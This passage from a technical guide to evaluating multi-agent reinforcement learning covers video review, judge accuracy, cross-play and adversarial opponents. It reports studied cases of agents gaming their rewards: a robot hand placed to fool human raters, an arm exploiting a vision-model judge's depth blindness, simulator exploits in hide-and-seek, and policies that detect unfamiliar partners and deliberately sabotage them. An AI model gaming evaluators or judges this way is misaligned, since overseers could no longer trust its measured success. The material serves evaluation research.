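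The two kinds of evidence also support different claims. The audit's measures describe policies that particular algorithms learned, and Tessera and colleagues note that stronger or weaker algorithms could produce different results on the same task. A successful open-loop policy shows that agents can score well on the task without using their observations, whichever algorithm found it. Training open-loop policies in SMAX and giving memoryless policies the time step would help to settle the matter there. If recurrent policies lost their advantage once memoryless ones had the time step, the nine maps would provide little evidence that agents remember anything about the battle.

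## Watching episodes and reviewing video

When evaluators test a policy designed to fail, they check only for a shortcut they have already thought of. For example, they might train an open-loop policy because they suspect that observations are unnecessary. Watching recorded episodes can reveal behavior that nobody suspected, and it can also show that a team with a poor score has nearly learned the task.

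### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

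An episode lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, and no agent earns a reward in that time. At each later step, the hiders get 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Neither team earns anything for touching an object.

Six phases of strategy appeared as the teams trained against each other.

| Phase | New behavior | Episodes of training before it appeared |
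|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Present early on |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

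The last figure comes from the Quanta Magazine article *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). The counts are approximate, and in another passage Baker and colleagues give 132.3 million episodes for reaching phase 4.

The fifth phase is known as box surfing. A seeker uses a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then grabs the box and moves with it. This works because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are not on the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. OpenAI, the company where most of them worked, wrote that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported."

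The reward would not have shown any of this. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat reward curve can mean that both teams are improving at the same pace or that both have stopped learning. A new skill may not raise the reward either. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do it. Baker and colleagues therefore call reward an insufficient metric. Ratings such as Elo, which estimate a player's strength from its results against others, can show that a policy beats its earlier versions, but not whether it has learned a new skill or improved an old one.

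The researchers also recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These statistics reflected some phases of learning well. The hiders, for example, locked more boxes during the preparation time once they had learned to build. Box surfing, however, appeared only as a slight rise in box movement. The statistic measured distance without direction, so seekers pushing boxes around at random could have caused the same rise. Someone has to watch the surfing before they can design a better measure, such as the distance a seeker travels while standing on a box.

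Watching episodes also revealed a skill that a separate test missed. As OpenAI pointed out, anyone who has watched hide-and-seek knows that the trained agents can build shelters. Yet when one of five follow-up tasks required building a shelter around a cylinder, these agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, and ended with the same reward. That result alone could suggest that hide-and-seek had taught them nothing about building, but the task measured how easily they could adapt the skill to a new setting.

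### Invention or fault

The paper counts box surfing among the six strategies that show what competition can produce, but later lists it among the unwanted behaviors that exploit inaccuracies in the environment.

These two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different claims. Surfing is good evidence that competition leads agents to strategies the designers did not foresee, since the game allowed it and it forced the other team to respond. It counts against the claim that the agents learn physically realistic skills that people would recognize, because a person standing on a box can't move it across a floor by pulling on it. The sixth phase is only a defense against surfing, so an evaluator testing this second claim should leave out both phases and count four.

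Leaving the arena is easier to classify. It is degenerate behavior, since the designers wanted a game inside the arena. Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarized OpenAI's findings, reported that without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run endlessly with it. The box kept them hidden, so they earned the same reward as hiders in a well-built shelter. To discourage this, the designers added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-meter square. A hider earns that much in ten steps of successful hiding. Hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

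### A review procedure

Baker and colleagues warn that judging progress by watching episodes will become impractical as environments grow. A fixed procedure makes reviewing video manageable and prevents reviewers from watching only what they hope to see.

1. Record every episode of the evaluation, including those that crash or run out of time.
2. Draw a random sample of episodes before anyone looks at the scores.
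3. Add the highest and lowest scorers, near misses and episodes of unusual length, and keep them separate from the random sample.
4. Watch all the agents at once, and then watch the episode again for each agent alone.
5. Write down what happened before learning the score or which policy produced the episode.
6. Have a second reviewer do the same independently, and report how often the two agree.

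Faults are most likely to be visible in the added episodes. Very high scores may come from an exploit. Near misses show whether the threshold is sensible, as in the invented parcel task, where 17 deliveries fail and 18 pass. Episodes of unusual length can reveal agents that have found a way to stop the game from progressing, like the motionless planes in *Riverraid*.

The wide view and the single-agent views show different problems. In the parcel task, the wide view shows two robots blocking each other in an aisle. Following one robot for the full ten minutes shows that it never picks anything up, which is easy to miss while three others are busy. Single-agent views alone are not enough, according to a user study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). Participants answered questions about how agents coordinate, using either separate diagrams of each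 agent's behavior or a summary designed to show cooperation. They did better with the summary, since those with separate diagrams had to compare them to work out the coordination. Participants' ratings showed only a limited preference for the summary, so how clear a view seems to a reviewer is a poor guide to how much it shows. The study used diagrams, and the effect may differ with video.

Hiding the score matters because reviewers may interpret the same long pause as caution if they know the episode succeeded and as confusion if they know it failed. Some robotics evaluations already hide which policy is being tested. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes one called RoboArena, which made double-blind comparisons of seven policies over 600 episodes at seven institutions.

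The percentage of episodes on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when the behavior is rare. Suppose each of two reviewers flags 10 of 100 episodes as degenerate, and they agree on only five of those. They also agree that 85 episodes are normal, so their overall agreement is 90%. If both had flagged 10% at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of episodes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

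κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.44, the reviewers probably have different ideas of what counts as degenerate, so they should discuss their differences and write a clearer definition.

Reviewers also need a rule for settling disagreements. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) took the majority verdict when several people had labeled the same recording. This gives each episode one label, but a two-to-one split then looks as clear as a unanimous verdict. It is better to report how much the reviewers agreed before any vote or discussion.

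### How the choice of clips affects judgment

Genuine recordings of the same policy can give different impressions depending on which episodes a viewer watches. For example, a team of robots might block its own aisle in five of 100 episodes, which are also the five lowest-scoring. The five highest-scoring episodes would then show no blockages, the five lowest would each show one, and a random five would have a 77% chance of showing none.

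Researchers call this problem policy summarization, which means choosing a few moments that give a person a fair idea of how an agent behaves. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 11 ways of choosing them in a study with 82 people. Some summaries contained only high points, only low points, only common situations or only rare ones, and others contained a mixture. The study concluded that people need a diverse set of moments to judge both what an agent can do and where it fails.

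Automatic selection can also introduce bias. HIGHLIGHTS, a standard algorithm, picks the moments when the choice of action matters most by the agent's own estimates. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared its clips with clips sampled uniformly from the agent's recordings by asking viewers to rank the agent's priorities. Uniform sampling is clearly better for finding degenerate behavior, because a robot that stays parked all day may never be in a situation that HIGHLIGHTS would select.

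Two tests from this research can also help check reviewers. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people saw a summary and then predicted the agent's actions in situations the summary had left out. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), they had to match a summary to the right agent from a group that included a short-sighted agent and one that acted at random. An evaluator can similarly mix in unlabeled clips of a random or single-worker policy. If reviewers notice nothing odd in those clips, their approval of the real policy is weak evidence that it works.

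### How many episodes to watch

If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of all episodes, a random sample of *n* episodes contains no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one example, this probability has to be 0.05 or less, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of episodes with the behavior | Episodes to watch | Viewing time at 10 seconds each | Viewing time at 10 minutes each |
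|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes | 50 hours |

For a team of four robots, watching each robot alone as well as the whole team multiplies these times by five.

The same formula gives an upper limit when the reviewer sees no examples. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, a reviewer who sees none in *n* episodes can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. If the reviewer sees none in 100 episodes, the behavior could still occur in up to about 3% of cases. Evaluations on physical robots are usually much smaller, and Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real-world trials. A reviewer who watches 20 trials and sees no examples can rule out only rates above about 14% at the same confidence level.

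These numbers assume that the reviewer recognizes the behavior every time. If the reviewer notices it only half the time, a behavior that occurs in 10% of episodes is as hard to find as one that occurs in 5%, and the reviewer needs to watch 59 episodes instead of 29.

The sample must also include episodes from every training run in the claim, because watching more episodes from one run doesn't show what happened in another. If one training run in five produces a shortcut, an evaluator has to examine 14 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

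Reviewers can find a rare behavior much faster by targeting certain episodes than by sampling at random. Suppose the behavior occurs in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and five of those 10 are among the 50 longest. A reviewer who watches the 50 longest will see it, while one who watches 50 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing it. But the behavior appears in 10% of the long episodes and 1% of all episodes, so reviewers should use only the random sample to estimate how common it is.

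### How video misleads

A single camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. A point at sideways position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* from the camera appears in the image at

(*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*),

where *f* depends on the lens. Two objects on the same line of sight have the same *X*/*Z* and *Y*/*Z*, so they appear in the same place. If a target is 2 meters from the camera and a gripper is 1.8 meters away on the same line, the gripper seems to be at the target although it is 20 cm short. The only other clue is that it looks 11% larger than it would at the target.

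OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which people watching video misjudged a robot's success. They watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a learning algorithm trained a simulated robot on a reward inferred from their choices. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped viewers judge depth.

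Students at Stanford University reproduced the problem in 2025 with a program as the judge. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3, a vision-language model (a program that takes images and text and outputs text), assigned a reward based on images of the scene. Before training, the students checked how well this reward tracked the true distance. The correlation between the reward and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper and the target were at the same depth. It was −0.2 when they were on the same line of sight, so the reward was not a useful measure of distance in that case.

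The arm then learned to exploit this weakness. In tests with 100 random targets, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions were in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, but the gripper came close enough to count as a success only 7% of the time.

To fix this, the students used a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. The pattern disappeared and the success rate rose to 41%. Most of the remaining failures were near misses. Success required ending within 0.05 units of the target, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12. This was a small project on one task, and long training times limited the number of runs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

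A second camera can reveal errors along the first camera's line of sight. An error of length *d* along that line appears with length *d* sin θ when viewed from a distant camera at an angle θ to the first. The whole error is visible at 90°, but only 17% of it is visible at 10°. An evaluator should therefore choose a second camera at a wide angle, preferably one not used in training. In a simulator, calculating the distance from the recorded positions is safer still.

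Video of a team can also leave it unclear which agent did what. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* that the built-in display of the StarCraft benchmark SMAC draws both teams' shots in the same color. Viewers often can't tell who is shooting and who is being hit, so they need the action log as well.

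### Using a model to watch the video

Pantè and colleagues used a video-language model to choose training tasks in a method they call Visual Inspection of Policies (VIP). Agents train on one SMAC map for 10 million steps. The model then receives a video of one episode, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next map and difficulty level.

In two cases, low win rates did not reflect most of what the agents had learned. In the first, the win rate was 0%, but the video showed the agents using an effective strategy to gain a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last remaining enemy. They were trained further on the same task, on the model's recommendation, and the win rate rose to about 80%. In the second, the agents won about 10% of episodes because they kept running out of time. The video showed them skillfully alternating between attacking and moving away,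 and even moving their most damaged member to the back. More training on that map raised the win rate to about 50%.

To measure how much the videos contributed, Pantè and colleagues repeated the method without them. They then trained the agents from each version for another 10 million steps on three maps that neither version had used. The table also includes agents trained on randomly chosen tasks. The win rates are averages over five runs.

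| Map | With video | Text only | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_4z | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3s5z | 76% | 21% | 59% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 53% | 51% | 49% |

The videos made a large difference on two of the three maps, but it is less clear that the model understood them. Its written instructions were not to repeat a task, and to choose an easier or different one when the win rate was below about 30%. Recommending the same task at 0% broke both rules, so the model may have acted on the video or failed to follow the instructions. Repeating the experiment with videos from unrelated episodes would help separate these explanations. On 3s5z, random tasks also worked better than those the text-only version chose, so its poor choices account for part of the gap there.

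VIP shows that video can contain useful information that a win rate lacks, but it didn't test whether a model can judge if an episode succeeded.

### How accurate automated judges are

*FailBench* directly tests how well 13 models judge success, using 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real successes that a model labels as successes and the share of real failures that it labels as failures. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

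The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. Models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved. On one set of assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts make contact or fit together, no model exceeded 60%. A majority vote of the three best models reached 78% overall and 55% on assembly. Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome helped more. It corrected 223 wrong judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong.

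One set in the benchmark contains 30 failures and no successes, so it measures false positives directly. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 18 of the 30 failures as successes with its recommended settings, and 13 with settings that made its answers less random. RoboFAC-7B recognized all 30 failures, but only because it answered "failure" to almost everything, and it scored close to 50% on the sets that contained both outcomes. A judge can therefore get a perfect score through a shortcut, just as a policy can, so the evaluator should test it on both successes and failures.

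Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma-4, the only model whose reasoning they read, tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a smaller test in which the errors were mostly successes judged as failures. GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, and matched the human label on 78. It accepted 10% of the failures as successes and rejected 34% of the successes.

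A judge trained on robot videos can be very accurate on the same type of robot. The judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from a robot type in its training data. The extra training did not improve its ratings for unfamiliar labs and robots, where it had an 89% chance of rating a random success above a random failure, compared with 90% for the model it was built from. In *FailBench*, too, the specialized judges that could be compared with the general models they came from did worse.

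These figures are probably optimistic for ambiguous episodes, because Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced any recording with a wrong or unclear label. All their recordings show robot arms at a table, mostly one at a time, so they provide little evidence about judging teams of mobile robots. Newer models may do better, and an evaluator can check by having people label about 100 local episodes and comparing their labels with the model's.

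### Accurate success rates and undetected shortcuts

A judge can get the success rate right while misjudging many episodes. If it accepts a share *r* of real successes and a share *f* of real failures, a policy with true success rate *s* will receive a measured rate of

*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*).

With GPT-5's results from the *OSCAR* test, *r* is 0.66 and *f* is 0.10. A policy that truly succeeds 60% of the time would then score 44%. A policy that truly succeeds 23% of the time would score 23%, because the false passes and false rejections cancel out, even though the judge would be wrong about roughly 15% of the episodes.

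*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success rates of robot policies from generated videos. Its world model, a program that predicts what will happen when a robot carries out given actions, generated videos for six policies in 90 sessions each, and GPT-5 judged them. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with those of the real robots and an average error of 2.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the method can rank these six policies and estimate how often they succeed. It doesn't show that the individual verdicts were correct, since errors in the videos and in the judgments may have offset one another.

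Judging only whether an episode succeeded won't reveal degenerate behavior, even if every verdict is correct. For policy B, where only one robot carries parcels, "success" is the correct answer. The evaluator has to ask about the behavior itself, for example whether every robot carried a parcel. In an early test in 2024, the model GPT-4V flagged undesirable behavior in robot videos with 69% accuracy.

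The number of frames also limits what a model can find. The *OSCAR* test and some *FailBench* tests used 32 still images per recording. For a ten-minute parcel episode, that is one image about every 19 seconds, so a one-second collision has about a 5% chance of appearing in any of them. Parked robots would be easy to see in the same images.

An imperfect judge can still reduce the work of human reviewers. Suppose that one robot stays parked in 20 of 1,000 episodes, and that a judge catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 116 episodes, 18 correctly and 98 wrongly. Only 16% of the flagged episodes show the behavior, but a person can watch 116 episodes instead of 1,000 and still see 18 of the 20 cases. The reviewer should also watch a random sample of the 884 unflagged episodes to look for missed cases. If a sample of 100 shows no parked robot, up to about 3% of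 the unflagged episodes, or about 26, could still contain one.

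## Changing partners, opponents and conditions

A team's episodes show only how its agents behave with one another. A cooperative score applies to a particular combination of policies, just as a win rate applies to a policy against particular opponents. An evaluator can find out how much a score depends on a partner, an opponent or a condition such as camera position by changing one of them and running the task again.

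### The cross-play matrix

In an invented version of the parcel task, two robots have to pass each other in a narrow aisle. Three separate training runs each produce a pair of robots. The pairs from runs 1 and 3 learn to keep right, and the pair from run 2 learns to keep left. The table shows how many parcels each combination delivers.

| First robot | Second robot from run 1 | Second robot from run 2 | Second robot from run 3 |
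|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 | 19 | 6 | 18 |
| From run 2 | 5 | 19 | 6 |
| From run 3 | 18 | 7 | 20 |

The diagonal entries are self-play scores, from robots that trained together, and the others are cross-play scores. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average score when the first robot comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*. For *S* training runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual summaries:

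self-play = (1/*S*) × the sum of all *J*(*i*, *i*)

cross-play = 1/(*S*(*S* − 1)) × the sum of all *J*(*i*, *j*) with *i* ≠ *j*

The invented robots average 19.3 parcels in self-play and 10 in cross-play, but no combination delivers close to 10. The robots follow two incompatible conventions (arbitrary choices that work as long as everyone makes the same one), and only the full matrix shows this.

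Wolski and colleagues saw similar clusters of scores in Yokai, a cooperative card game. With one version of their algorithm, three of the eight training runs were clearly weaker than the rest. Of the 56 ordered pairings between different runs, 36 include at least one of those three, so a few poor runs can lower the cross-play mean even if the other runs are compatible with each other.

### Conventions in Hanabi

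Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain the problem with a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate runs have only a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they score 0.11 on average when paired. Agents that have not trained together do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

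Their algorithm, Other-Play, finds such choices by training each agent with a partner that uses randomly changed labels. For a two-player policy π, it maximizes

E[ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colors of the cards, so the agents can't agree that a hint about red cards secretly means "play your newest card."

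In Hanabi, players see their teammates' cards but not their own. They give one another hints and try to build five stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 policies with each of four methods, using several network designs and random seeds. The base method, SAD, was at the time the best learning algorithm for Hanabi in self-play. An optional extra task trains the network to predict whether a card is playable.

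| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods' self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but their cross-play scores range from almost zero to near the self-play level. The methods would look equivalent if compared only on self-play.

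They also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play policy and one with a leading self-play policy. Two different people played each deck, one with each policy. Other-Play averaged 15.75 and the self-play policy 9.15, with Other-Play scoring higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tying on two. The self-play policy had scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed from it only in their random seed, so its compatibility with those policies did not carry over to people.

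### How far cross-play scores carry over

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger discrepancy in two-player Hanabi. The researchers paired policies with partners from separate training runs of the same method. They also used two kinds of outside partners, bots trained on human games and Will-Hanabi, which follows a published set of conventions popular with human players.

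| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with more randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
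| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

More randomness in training raised IPPO's cross-play score by almost nine points, to within 0.05 of its self-play score, but its results with the outside partners did not clearly improve. The separate runs had evidently converged on the same conventions, but not on those the outside partners used. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat cross-play between runs as necessary but not sufficient for coordination with unfamiliar partners.

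A person who had never seen the published conventions might do badly with the Will-Hanabi bot too. The score with this bot is evidence about players who have agreed on those conventions beforehand, which is how many people play Hanabi.

Cross-play scores between runs do seem to predict how well policies play with partners trained using slightly different versions of the same code. Wolski and colleagues varied details of the code, such as the learning rate schedule and the initial network weights, in the way independent programmers might. Other-Play policies scored 4.89 in Yokai with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The test covered one algorithm in one game, and the researchers first discarded 11 of 22 versions for poor self-play scores.

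### Human partners in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, earning 20 points per dish. The researchers trained some agents in self-play or with a population of other agents, and others with a model that imitated recorded human players.

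Sixty people, each paired with one type of agent, then played five kitchen layouts. The agents that had trained with the human model scored higher than both other types on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the other two. Overall, their advantage over each of the other types was statistically significant.

The researchers' observations help explain the difference. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for a person to take soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around some of these habits, which is probably why the agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated human partner.

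Another explanation, which Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, is that an unfamiliar partner leads an agent into situations it never met in training, where it may fail even if the two have no conflicting conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2* by starting training episodes from situations that mixed pairs of policies had produced. Each policy still trained only with itself.

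| Layout | Standard training: self-play | Cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappears. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores more than double, but self-play scores also rise, so the gap remains at 71 points. Reporting only the gap would understate the improvement in cross-play. The varied starting states also came from the same ten policies later used as test partners, so the partners were not complete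 strangers.

In their new version of the game, only some cooks can see which recipe to prepare, and wrong dishes can lose points. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, a cook can give up points to show the recipe to a partner. In the Test-Time layouts, the cooks must work out a set of signals during the episode, using feedback on whether each delivery was correct. Varied starts no longer helped much. The table also includes two language models from Chirra and colleagues' study. Each model wrote a policy as a program, tested it only with copies of itself and revised it for up to two hours.

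| Method | Grounded Coordination Simple: self-play | Cross-play | Test-Time Simple: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play training | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 |
| Varied starts | 156 | −17 | 161 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 | 174 | 172 |

Gessler and colleagues expected these layouts to require new algorithms, but more capable language models were enough. Some gaps between self-play and cross-play scores remain. On a wider Test-Time layout, programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play.

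Separate runs of one language model share what the model learned in its original training, so they are less independent than policies trained from scratch. Chirra and colleagues partly addressed this by pairing programs from different models, and these pairs still did better than the best earlier cross-play results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked, which makes it less likely that it had memorized solutions.

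### Partners that sabotage strangers

The quality of an evaluation with unfamiliar partners depends on which partners are used. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommends pairing an agent with partners it did not train with, and reporting how those partners score with one another as a check on their diversity. If two partners do well in self-play but badly together, they probably use different conventions.

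Some researchers have turned this check into a training objective. Given an existing policy π\*, they train a new policy π to maximize

*J*(π, π) − α*J*(π, π\*),

where α sets how strongly the training rewards incompatibility. The hope is that π will discover another sensible way to play. However, π can also earn a high value by recognizing strangers and deliberately failing with them.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) reports that policies trained this way identified whether they were playing with copies of themselves and, if not, ruined the game by playing unplayable cards. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls the recognition signal a handshake. In its Overcooked illustration, one cook puts a plate in an odd place, and a partner from the same training run picks it up. If the plate stays where it is, the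 first cook sabotages the rest of the episode.

They measured the effect in Balance Beam, where two players on a line of five positions earn a high reward for landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Training for low cross-play produced a mean cross-play score of −0.39. In 16% of cross-play games a player stepped off the line, which no sensible convention includes.

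To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added mixed play. Each training episode begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switches without notice to self-play, where the policy earns its normal reward. The policy can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that its partner is a stranger, so sabotage can reduce its own reward. At the best setting, nobody stepped off the line, the self-play score rose from 1.62 to the maximum of 2, and the cross-play score was 0.20. The lowest cross-play score therefore came from the pair that used sabotage rather than the pair with the most useful difference in strategy. Cui and colleagues use a related method in Hanabi, randomly changing the assumed partner at every step during training.

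The partner pool used in training also affected how well agents scored with people. Sarkar and colleagues trained agents on different pools and had 25 people play Overcooked with them in the ring-shaped kitchen. The agent whose pool came from mixed play averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the one whose pool came from low cross-play alone and 2.08 for an agent trained in ordinary self-play.

Requiring good self-play scores doesn't filter out saboteurs, because saboteurs also score well in self-play. Evaluators can detect them more effectively by watching the worst cross-play episodes and counting actions that would be harmful under any convention. If saboteurs remain, an agent may receive a low score for failing to cooperate with a partner that made cooperation impossible.

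### Opponents that exploit one policy

In competitive tasks, a policy can beat every opponent it trained with and still lose to one that could hardly beat anyone else. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers fixed the policy of a runner that had trained extensively in self-play, then trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

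The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner then moved badly and failed to reach the line. This blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It had trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training.

To check that the blocker wasn't physically obstructing the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a constant value typical of the start of a game.

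| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent made the runner worse against the normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning by changing what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to win.

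Further training against the adversarial blocker protected the runner from that opponent. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found another blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically interfering with it. A high win rate against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence that a policy will beat an opponent trained to exploit it. Training such an opponent is a more direct test, although failing to find one that wins doesn't prove that none exists.

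### Win rates and ratings when strategies form a cycle

The four policies in the table form a cycle, so no ranking from strongest to weakest can describe the results. The adversarial blocker usually beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker usually beats the runner that can't see, and the runner that can't see almost always beats the adversarial blocker.

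Elo ratings assume such a ranking. The system gives each player one number *R*, and predicts that player A beats player B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

In an invented game, Rush beats Build, Build beats Guard, and Guard beats Rush, each 90% of the time. If a tournament contains one player of each type, all three win half their games and receive the same rating. The ratings then predict an even chance in every match, although one player in each match has a 90% chance of winning.

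Adding more players of one type changes the average win rates. Suppose the tournament has one Rush player, eight Build players and one Guard player, and every pair plays equally often. Rush wins 81% of its games and Guard wins 19%. The best-fitting Elo ratings put Rush about 470 points above Guard and predict that Rush will win 94% of their matches, but Rush wins only 10% of them.

An average win rate or Elo rating can describe how well a policy does in a particular pool, but it doesn't establish which of two policies would win a match. A matrix of win rates for each pair directly shows any cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Evaluators should avoid filling the pool with near-copies, such as successive versions from one training run, because these raise the rating of any policy that beats that type.

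### Tasks with mixed motives

In many tasks, the agents' interests only partly overlap. Melting Pot, a collection of test games from the AI company DeepMind, covers these mixed-motive tasks as well as purely cooperative and competitive ones. Developers train agents in a game and then submit them for testing with a background population of agents that the submitted ones have never encountered. The submitted agents may be the majority or the minority in the test group. Their score is the average reward per submitted agent, excluding the background agents' rewards.

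Changing an agent's partners tests whether it can deal with unfamiliar behavior, but an agent can score well without cooperating. In a hypothetical game, apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean, and seven background agents clean it regularly. A visitor that helps them scores 20 apples, while one that only picks apples scores 30 because the background agents do the cleaning.

The organizers of a 2023 Melting Pot contest and their colleagues found evidence of this problem in the submissions. They estimated each submission's cooperative abilities from its results in situations that required those abilities to different degrees. The top submissions were more likely to earn their high scores where cooperation was not required, and some lower-scoring submissions had stronger cooperative abilities. A claim about cooperation therefore needs scores from situations that require it, and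 preferably the background agents' rewards too.

### Changing one thing during an episode

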